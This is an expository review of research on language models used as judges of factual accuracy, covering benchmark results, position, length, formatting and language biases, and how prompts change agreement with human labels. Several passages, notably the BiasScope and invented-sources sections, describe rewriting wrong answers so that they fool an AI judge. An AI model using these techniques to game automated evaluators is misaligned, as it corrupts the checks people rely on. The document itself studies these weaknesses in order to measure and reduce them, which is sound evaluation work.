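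Among the general-purpose models tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%. LMUnit, a specialised judge based on Qwen2.5-72B, did best with 87.2%.

These scores understate pair accuracy because the accurate answer has to beat three others. If a judge ranks all four answers and puts the accurate one first, it wins all three of its pairs. It still wins two if it comes second, and none if it comes last. Gemini's 75.5% could therefore correspond to a pair accuracy anywhere from 75.5% to about 92%.

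The labels also came from language models. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. They checked only some of the rest by hand. If both models made the same mistake, a judge that picked the truthful answer would be marked wrong, so even the best possible judge might not score 100%.

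Claude 3.7 Sonnet had agreed with every label that survived the filtering, but when it took the test as a judge, it chose the labelled answer only 73.3% of the time. One possible reason is that the standard rating prompt includes helpfulness, depth and creativity as criteria, as well as accuracy. Chance may also have contributed, because Malik and colleagues kept items on which Claude had agreed once, and it might not agree every time.

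Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer models on the whole benchmark except its questions with several right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and put the best answer first in 71.7% of cases. The figure covers safety, mathematics, relevance and following instructions as well as factuality. Lail and Markham work for a company that sells evaluation tools, though they published their code.

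They also added a sentence telling the judge to focus on false claims and hallucinations, but it made no statistically clear difference on the factuality questions, where the margin of error was about four percentage points. The broad wording of the standard prompt may therefore not explain much of Claude's lower score.

### Is it better to show the judge one answer or two?

Son and colleagues showed judges 54 false answers from KUDGE, each with a planted error, both alone and beside the original answer. When shown only the false answer, Claude and GPT-4o each named the error in 9 cases. When also shown the original, Claude named it in 32 and GPT-4o in 26.

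The pairs made the judge's task unusually easy, so this result is weaker support for pairwise judging than it seems. The two answers were nearly identical, and the judge only had to find the passage that differed and decide which version was false. A judge with no knowledge of the subject could identify the actual error about half the time by picking one of the two versions at random. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely need to compare two almost identical answers in practice.

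Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that style swayed a judge more often when it compared two answers than when it scored them separately. They took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and had a model rewrite the one the judge had rejected. The rewrite was more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, but was meant to keep the same facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the pair. When it scored the answers separately, their order changed in only about 9% of cases.

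Those figures measure how often the judge changed its choice, not how often it was right. Tripathi and colleagues tested accuracy with questions whose formatting rules a program could check, such as "Reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both worked well when the answers differed only in whether they followed the rules. When a model made the worse answer sound more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three rules. Accuracy with separate scores hardly changed.

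The test was about following instructions, so it doesn't measure how often confidence makes a judge prefer a falsehood. The judges were also open models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. But the results are consistent with those from KUDGE. Seeing a second answer draws the judge's attention to the differences between the two. If one says "founded in 1913" and the other says "founded in 1931", the comparison helps the judge find the error. If both give the same date but one sounds more confident, the comparison draws attention to the tone. Answers from two real chatbots usually differ in many ways, so a tester shouldn't expect an improvement as large as the one in KUDGE.

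Separate scores have their own weakness. Malik and colleagues found that judges often gave the same rating to several answers even when only one was right. But when Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, the separate scores correctly tied in 85–93% of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%.

Lail and Markham reduced ties from 20.4% of cases to 4.5% by asking for eight scores per answer and averaging them. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Much of that improvement may come from breaking ties, because they counted every tie as a failure. If they had given half a point for each two-way tie, as Malik and colleagues did, the single-score judge could have reached as much as 82%.

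*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) puts all four answers from the same benchmark in one prompt and asks the judge to pick the best one. Its judges can't give the ties that made up most of GPT-5.4's failures, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Lail and Markham's.

### Training on two answers to judge one

A developer can also use pairs to train a judge that will later judge one answer at a time. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a version as similar as possible but meant to have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both checks agreed with the intended labels. They then trained Qwen on the single answers and the pairs together.

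They measured performance with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the results for the two labels, and 100% is perfect. All the tests used single-answer judging:

| Training | Hallucination | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| Single answers only | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Pairs only | 90.8% | 81.6% |
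| Single answers and pairs | 99.6% | 97.7% |

Training on pairs alone helped only a little, as we would expect, because a judge can rank pairs correctly without a reliable cut-off between true and false answers. The judge learns from single answers where to put the cut-off, and from pairs which difference should change the verdict.

The 99.6% probably overstates the trained Qwen model's ability to detect hallucinations. Its training examples came from six sources, including HaluEval, and the hallucination test appears to be based on HaluEval too. A judge trained on HaluEval's labels could learn to rely on the difference in length between its truthful and hallucinated answers. Without such training, GPT-5.6 scored 87.5% on the same test and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 91.0%. The Qwen model may have been better at recognising this dataset's hallucinations without being a better fact-checker. Zangooei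 and colleagues also didn't compare single-answer and pairwise judging at test time, so their results don't show which is more accurate.

### Small errors in long answers

Judges find large errors much more easily than small ones. When Son and colleagues showed the judges one answer at a time, the results depended heavily on how much of the text the planted error had changed:

| What the error changed | Number of answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet named it | GPT-4o named it |
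|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| A sentence | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| A paragraph | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The groups are small, but the difference between changed words and changed paragraphs is too large to be due to chance. A changed paragraph often clashes with the rest of an answer, so a judge can notice it without knowing the subject, while a wrong name or date can fit perfectly.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how the mistakes in the false answers arose. For about half of the factuality items in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues told models to make subtle mistakes. In the rest, models made mistakes unprompted. Reward models found the unprompted mistakes harder to detect, which suggests that high accuracy on prompted mistakes may overstate how well a judge detects unprompted ones. Malik and colleagues report this for reward models, not for general-purpose models with a judging prompt,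 but it would be risky to assume that the latter don't have the same weakness.

### Knowing the answer

*JudgeBench* compared how often four models answered its questions correctly with how often they picked the correct answer from a pair. The overall results were close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.6% when it answered the questions itself and 64.3% as a judge. On the knowledge questions, all four did at least slightly better as judges:

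| Model (2024) | Answering knowledge questions | Judging knowledge pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 49.4% |

The two columns have different baselines because the questions have up to ten options and a pair has two. Even so, the results suggest that a judge is unlikely to be reliable on subjects where it often answers questions incorrectly.

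Son and colleagues found a similar effect with harder questions. On English pairs made from school and college exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B chose the correct answer 83.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% on English pairs from GPQA, which has much harder science questions, and Qwen2-72B's fell from 78.9% to 41.4%. A stronger model also wrote the answers to the harder questions, so the questions' difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

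A tester can use this relationship to screen a judge before it ranks any answers. If a model can't answer a sample of the questions itself, the tester has little reason to trust its choices between other models' answers.

### Reasoning before the verdict

With the simple prompt in *JudgeBench*, the judge only picks a response, while with the more elaborate one it first writes its own answer and then analyses both responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge pairs rose from 44.2% with the simple prompt to 50.6% with the elaborate one, a gain of ten pairs out of 154. The prompts differ in other ways too, so writing an answer first may not explain all of the improvement. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it could even lead the judge to reject the correct response.

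More reasoning seems to help more with logic than with facts. Thinking for longer can help a model find a missed step in a puzzle, but not a date it never learned. When o3-mini's effort setting went from low to high, its score rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on the reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on the knowledge pairs. On the knowledge pairs, the medium setting scored slightly lower than the low one.

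A model can also argue about the answers before the verdict. In *Verdict*, Kalra and Tang (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer, then decide. They report 63.55% on JudgeBench, compared with 56.57% for GPT-4o alone. They were promoting their company's own software, and the two figures may not come from the same pairs. No whole number of correct choices out of 350 gives 63.55%, but 394 out of 620 does, and 620 is the total when the pairs from GPT-4o and Claude are combined, as in *BiasScope* (2026). The 63.55% could also be an average over several runs.

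### References and search

If the judge doesn't know the answer, a tester can supply it. With "Canberra" as the reference answer, the judge only has to compare two texts, which is much easier than answering a geography question.

A reference answer helps the judge check only the claims it covers. If the reference is just "Canberra" and both answers name Canberra, but one adds a false founding date, the judge can't use the reference to tell which answer is truthful.

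Search could fill such gaps if the judge looks up the right claim, but the single-answer results from KUDGE suggest that it may not. Claude and GPT-4o missed almost every one-word error when they saw the altered answer alone, and a judge that doesn't flag a word as doubtful has no reason to search for it. It is safer to split the answer into separate claims and check each one, as the best-performing programs in Gatti Pinheiro's tests did with a reference. This takes more work per answer, and the judge still has to recognise whether the source it finds is reliable and supports the claim.

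## What besides truth changes the judge's choice?

A judge that can't determine which of two answers is true still has to pick one, and its choice may then depend on the order of the answers, their length or how confident they sound. A tester can remove some of these influences fairly easily, but others are hard even to measure.

### Answer order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of its place in the prompt. A tester can check for it by showing the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer both times. A judge that chose at random would score about 50%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related measure, *preference fairness*, of how much a judge favours one position.

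Suppose a judge compares "Canberra" with "Sydney" and then judges 99 similar pairs. On 60 pairs it picks the truthful answer in both orders. On 10 it picks the false answer in both orders, perhaps because the false answer is longer. On the other 30 it picks whichever answer comes first. Its position consistency is 70%, but its score depends on how the tester arranges the pairs and counts the results:

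| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Truthful answer always first | 90% |
| Truthful answer always second | 60% |
| Both orders, half a point for a split verdict | 75% |
| Both orders, no points for a split verdict | 60% |

Judging each pair in both orders removes the 30-point gap between the first two rows, but it doesn't correct the 10 pairs where the judge picks the false answer in either order. Judging each pair once in a random order takes half as many judgments and would also give about 75% on average, but the tester couldn't see which verdicts depended on the order.

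Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, tested three models as judges of short messages meant to help school students manage their work on an essay. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro each wrote 198 messages, and each then judged all 594 resulting pairs in both orders. Human experts found 48 messages with a clear "hallucination", here meaning a conflict with the prompt that produced the message. Pairing these with hallucination-free messages from the same prompts gave 80 pairs in which the right choice was known.

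| Judge | Same choice in both orders | Leaned to the first | Leaned to the second | Chose the clean message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71.2% | 20.4% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.3% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 21.7% | 7.7% | 48% |

Gemini-Pro was the most consistent judge and showed no clear bias, yet it did little better than guessing on the hallucinations. The judge in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, was also consistent, giving the same verdict more than 90% of the time when the two answers switched places. But it tended to pick a winner even when both answers contained hallucinations, and confidently presented hallucinations misled it more easily.

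### Newer judges and close answers

The judges in the study of student messages date from 2023. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models, most of them newer, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and called their position bias negligible. The share of pairs on which a judge chose the first answer minus the share on which it chose the second was never more than 0.04. But the two answers in each pair were identical, and the judge could declare a tie. A judge can easily recognise two copies of the same text, so this is weak evidence about pairs that differ.

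Results on such pairs are less reassuring. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena and found a position consistency of 87.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 83.7% for Gemma 4 26B and 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used machine-written news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts in 908 cases. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for either position.

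Small judge models can be less consistent than a coin flip. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The direction of the bias can also change with the material. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on one set of texts could therefore make the bias worse on another.

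Position matters most when two answers are close in quality. If a judge gave the first answer a one-point bonus, a truthful answer it rated three points higher would win in either place, but one it rated only half a point higher would win only when it came first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found this pattern in GPT-4, whose verdicts depended heavily on order when the answers' scores were within a point of each other but were fairly stable when the gap was three or more. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes the bias as strongest when the gap is small.

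Answer order is a problem for hallucination tests because it influences the judge most when the judge doesn't know which answer is correct. For example, "Canberra, founded in 1913" and "Canberra, founded in 1931" will look equally good to a judge that doesn't know the date.

### Labels and ties

A judge may also prefer an answer because of its label. Soumik cites a 2026 benchmark, *JudgeSense*, in which eight of nine judges had a habit of always answering A. Answer A normally comes first, so such a result doesn't show whether the judge prefers the letter or the position. Swapping the answers controls for both preferences, because each answer appears once as A and once as B.

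On Ballı's repaired Turkish pairs, switching the labels from A and B to 1 and 2 apparently never changed GLM's choice. These pairs were easy, though, and labels could matter more when a judge is unsure.

If ties are allowed, an unsure judge can declare one instead of guessing, but some judges rarely or never do. With the same prompt, GPT-4-Turbo declared a tie in 7.6% of Qian and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-3.5-Turbo in 0.1% and Gemini-Pro in none.

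A tester can also record a tie whenever the judge picks different winners in the two orders, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes as a widely used method. Its effect on measured agreement depends on the answer key. On MT-Bench, where human voters sometimes declared ties, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% in Soumik's tests. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%.

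To measure pair accuracy, a tester can run both orders and average the results, even on sets like LLMBar. Soumik's conclusion that testers should avoid swapping on these sets seems wrong. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as a failure, as in the last row of the Canberra example. A judge that sees the pair only once gets about half of these doubtful cases right by luck. If each split verdict earned half a point, most of the accuracy lost by swapping should return.

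Asking for written reasoning is a less dependable way to reduce position bias. When Soumik added step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria to the swapped prompts, ties from Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, because its verdicts on the two orders disagreed less often. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges had fewer extreme swings between orders when they wrote no reasoning.

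### Length

To test for a preference for length, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their size without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
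| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

No single correction for length would work for all five judges. All five preferred a complete answer to a cut-down version of it 88–100% of the time, so length alone didn't determine their choices. In the study of student messages, the judges even favoured texts that exceeded the requested 100 words, although GPT-4-Turbo's preference was slight.

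Those experiments concern general quality. Yin and colleagues included a test with right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, in which length favoured the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b still chose the right answer about 95% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 76.4% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In one, they added a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt. In the other, self-critique, the judge checked its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decided again. The warning about length slightly lowered Gemma's accuracy, to 75.4%, whereas self-critique raised it to 91.6%. Self-critique helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, but it requires extra calls to the model.

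To test whether a judge favours its own first verdict, Yin and colleagues told Claude that the verdict came from a different model. This changed Claude's results by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### Formatting

Chatbots often use Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik gave judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, showing each pair in both orders. On the same kind of scale as before, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. Requiring step-by-step reasoning left most of the preference in place, at 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude.

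Ballı asked a question closer to truthfulness, namely which of two answers was more faithful to a text. Both were the same true answer, but one began with a Markdown bullet. The figures are the share of cases in which the judge chose the version with the bullet:

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
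| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek usually rejected the bulleted version of short texts but chose it four times out of five for long ones. Ballı concludes that the judges have real style preferences, but that text length affects how strong those preferences are and sometimes which style they favor.

However, Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so the test can't separate style from position. A judge that always picked the slot with the plain version would score 0.00, just as Gemini did on the long texts. A fixed preference for one slot couldn't explain DeepSeek's change, but a preference that varied with text length could. Repeating the test with the order reversed would have shown whether position was responsible. The short and long texts also came from different models, with DeepSeek producing the short Turkish ones and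 Gemini the long ones.

A judge that strongly prefers one of two equally true answers for a quality such as formatting doesn't necessarily choose a false answer for the same quality. Yin and colleagues gave wrong mathematics answers professional formatting, with equations and step headings, and left the right answers plain. The three judges still chose the right answer 91–98% of the time. Warning them about formatting made all three slightly less accurate, while self-critique made them slightly more accurate.

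Formatting may therefore distort a win rate more, since two good systems will produce many pairs in which both answers are truthful. The obvious remedy is to put both answers in the same format before judging. Soumik recommends this but didn't test it as one of the nine strategies.

### Confident wording and invented sources

Yin and colleagues built two further tests from TruthfulQA. In one, a model made the false answers assertive and the true ones hesitant. In the other, it gave the false answers invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon, while the true answers cited nothing. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer:

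| Judge | Assertive wording | Invented sources | Invented sources, with a warning | Invented sources, with self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Assertive wording misled the judge much less than the older results from Tripathi and colleagues might suggest. Invented sources misled it far more than assertive wording did. Both tests used the same questions, so the judge's ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain the difference.

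Claude was wrong about 106 of the 500 pairs with invented sources. When given the warning, it corrected 62 of these and, judging by the totals, changed three right choices to wrong ones. With self-critique, it corrected only 28. In a typical failure, Claude recognised that the source was fake and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

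The warning probably helps less in practice. Only the false answers cited sources, so a judge could do well by distrusting every citation. Truthful answers often cite real sources, and the same warning might lead a judge to reject them.

Yin and colleagues also tried an external critic, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of bias. On the three kinds of bias it had not been trained to detect, the critic lowered accuracy in five of nine cases and reduced Gemma's position consistency from 83.7% to 60.4%.

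The tester's own prompt can contain misleading cues too. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, kept pairs of code samples fixed and changed the prompt around them, for example by suggesting that one sample was a refined version. Such cues often raised accuracy when they favoured the right sample and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. A distraction in the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on one task from 77.46% to 62.51%. A tester should at least remove model names and any hint that one answer improves on the other.

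### Wrong answers rewritten to appeal to a judge

All these tests start from a bias that somebody suspected. *BiasScope* has a language model search for new ones:

1. The model rewrites the wrong answers in a set of pairs to exploit known biases, while trying to keep them wrong.
2. The judge chooses between the answers and explains its choices.
3. The model reads the explanations of the judge's mistakes and proposes new biases, such as a preference for unusual information.
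4. It rewrites the wrong answers in *JudgeBench* to exploit each proposed bias, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises.

For seven small judges, the biases that passed screening raised the error rate on *JudgeBench* by an average of 6.9 percentage points. This probably overstates their effect, because a bias passed only if it raised errors on *JudgeBench*, and some will have done so by chance.

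Rewriting also made the answers longer. On RewardBench, rewriting raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length was not the main cause, even though the cut removed 86% of the increase. This drop doesn't prove that length was responsible, because cutting off the end of an answer can also remove the appealing material or the conclusion. A tester who wants to control for length would do better to write both answers to the same length.

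The researchers then made a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They produced 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept the 1,341 that fooled Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. Human reviewers removed 163 because the supposedly wrong answer now matched the right one. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. These aren't typical error rates, because the pairs were selected for having fooled a judge.

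Training on rewritten examples slightly lowered the error rate on RewardBench, from 14.3% to 13.3% for a Mistral model and from 21.5% to 20.3% for a Llama model.

### Language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in English and 14 other languages. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba.

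They also paired English answers with answers in another language. To separate a preference for English from ordinary mistakes, they compared the judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English with its accuracy when the wrong answer was in English. If a judge scored 90% in the first case and 70% in the second, its average accuracy would be 80%, and its preference for English would be the 20-point difference.

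Some pairs had one answer in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, the judges usually favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always still favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the other one. Most judges saw these pairs in both orders, but GPT-5.1 saw them in only one, so the order of the answers may have affected its results.

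Judges may prefer answers in English because they favour predictable text and most models are most familiar with English. Predictability is measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and language still affected the choice when perplexity was equal. Familiarity therefore explains only part of the preference. Putting both answers in the same language would prevent a direct preference for English, but it wouldn't make a judge better at comparing answers in Swahili.

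### The judge's own writing

A judge might also prefer text that it or a related model wrote, because that text is more predictable to it. This is hard to test because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, researchers can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

In the study of student messages, GPT-4-Turbo chose its own messages in about 76% of the untied comparisons, roughly 25 percentage points more often than the other two judges chose them. Qian and colleagues call this a strong bias, but GPT-4-Turbo may often have been right to prefer its own messages. The experts found no clear hallucinations in 144 of them, compared with 29 in 144 from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 19 in 144 from Gemini-Pro.

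The same preference casts doubt on GPT-4-Turbo's 70% accuracy on the hallucination pairs. It had written the clean message in 48 of the 80 pairs and none of the hallucinated ones. If it had chosen its own message 76% of the time in those 48 pairs and guessed in the rest, it would have scored

0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 66%

This is within the margin of error of the actual result, so the test can't show how much of the 70% came from recognising hallucinations.

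Faulty data can also make authorship seem to affect the judge's choice. In Ballı's original Turkish data, DeepSeek chose the true answer in only 88% of the pairs it had written. After the repair, it chose the true answer every time.

If both answers come from the same model, as in *JudgeBench*, the judge can't choose between them by favoring one model's writing. If two systems are competing, the tester can use a mixed panel of judges or a single judge from a third developer, though the panel's members may share other biases. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, clearly preferred Markdown, so Markdown would probably win a majority vote too.

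A panel's high score can also hide a fault in the test. On Ballı's defective Turkish pairs, the majority of three judges still chose the true answer 96.2% of the time.

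## How closely do judges agree with human annotators, and how much does the prompt matter?

Comparing a judge model's verdicts with human labels can reveal bias or gaps in its knowledge. Researchers who do this have found anything from perfect agreement to almost none, and in one case the prompt caused most of the difference.

That case comes from Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki, who had three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer the same 300 questions, about a hundred each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. Agreement between the two annotators had a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88).

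Seven models then judged the same 900 answers, one at a time, with the reference answer in the prompt. Four were commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.7) and three were small open ones (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each judge worked under two main prompts:

- The *faithfulness prompt* defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids the use of outside knowledge.
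- The *correctness prompt* says that information missing from the reference is not a hallucination unless it is false. It lets vague answers and refusals pass, and takes the judge through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

A longer correctness prompt, with extra rules for reference answers such as "unknown", gave no consistent improvement.

### From 99% hallucinated to 59%

Mistral's 300 answers show how much the prompt can matter. The human annotator marked 153 (51%) as hallucinated. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 (99%), including all 153 hallucinations and 144 of the 147 truthful answers.

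GPT-5.4 and the annotator agreed on 156 answers, or 52%. A judge that flagged 99% of the answers at random would have agreed with the annotator on about 51%, so kappa is 0.021.

Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 176 of the same answers, or about 59%. It missed 17 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 40 truthful answers. Agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.619.

GPT-5.4 may have been following the faithfulness prompt correctly. The reference answers are short and Mistral's tended to be long, so most of Mistral's answers probably contained something the reference didn't support. A program trained only to check whether one text supports another flagged 138 of the 147 truthful answers, almost as many as GPT-5.4 did.

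Valjakka and colleagues also removed the added details from a set of answers and judged them again under the faithfulness prompt. The share of truthful answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the added details caused much of the disagreement but not all of it.

### Judges that didn't follow the pattern

The effect of the prompt varied widely among the judges. These are the results for Mistral's answers, of which the annotator marked 51% as hallucinated:

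| Judge | Flagged, faithfulness prompt | Kappa | Flagged, correctness prompt | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 0.021 | 59% | 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.194 | 54% | 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% | 0.389 | 46% | 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 0.693 | 52% | 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.378 | 36% | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0.213 | 45% | 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 0.278 | 13% | 0.218 |

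Claude's results hardly changed. The faithfulness prompt told it to fail unsupported claims, but it seems to have let most true additions pass anyway. That suits a tester who wants factual correctness, but someone checking whether a summary sticks to its source might consider it a fault. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why Claude and GPT-5.4 differ so much. They also have no human labels for reference faithfulness, so their results can't show which of the two applied that criterion better.

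Llama-3-8B became far too lenient under the correctness prompt and missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. Its kappa fell on Mistral's answers and its own but rose on Gemma's.

With the correctness prompt, the best judges came fairly close to the level of agreement between humans. Claude gave the same label as the main annotator on 788 of the 900 answers (87.6%), while the second annotator matched the main annotator on 90.3% of the smaller set.

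### The criterion or the layout?

The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so either difference could have caused the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues separated the two by writing another pair of prompts. One put the faithfulness criterion into a series of yes-or-no questions, and the other stated the correctness criterion in a few lines. GPT-5-mini judged all 900 answers under each of the four prompts, with these kappas:

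| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the correctness prompt raised kappa by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered it, perhaps because the judge then applied the wrong criterion more strictly. A short definition of correctness achieved most of the gain. It included a sentence saying that true information absent from the reference is not a hallucination.

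This control used only GPT-5-mini, so structure could matter more for other judges. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that prompts for judging summaries can also give different results when the criterion stays the same. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on faithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

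Qwen2.5-72B scored 68.8% on meeting summaries with a prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark and 83.4% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But o3-mini did better with the FACTS prompt on a harder set of summaries, scoring 68.8% against 63.3%. So a prompt that works well for one judge and set of texts may be a poor choice for another.

### Does this apply to pairs?

Valjakka and colleagues always showed their judges one answer and a reference, never two competing answers, so applying the results to pairwise judging is an inference.

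The inference is reasonable when both answers are true, because a judge told to look for unsupported claims would tend to prefer the shorter one. The effect could be much smaller when one answer is false. Under the faithfulness prompt, "Sydney" and "Canberra, founded in 1913" both count as hallucinated, but a judge that has to choose between them may still prefer the second, because it names the right city.

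A tester could measure the effect by having the judge compare the same pairs under both criteria and counting how many choices change. When GPT-5-mini judged single answers, switching between the two short prompts changed 29.6% of its labels.

### People and a judge order the same responses

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did have people compare pairs. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, they had one model repeatedly rewrite prompts to make another hallucinate. A judge, Llama-3.1-8B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for one of two types of hallucination. They call a hallucination *extrinsic* if it adds something the source doesn't support, and *intrinsic* if it misinterprets the task or reasons wrongly from the source.

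To check the scores, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared two responses at a time. They chose the response more detached from its prompt for extrinsic hallucination, and the one with more logical inconsistencies for intrinsic hallucination. They could also answer that both were good or both were bad.

| Type of hallucination | Majority agreed with the judge's order | Agreement among the workers |
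|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | 85% of pairs | 0.64 |
| Intrinsic | 100% of pairs | 0.64 |

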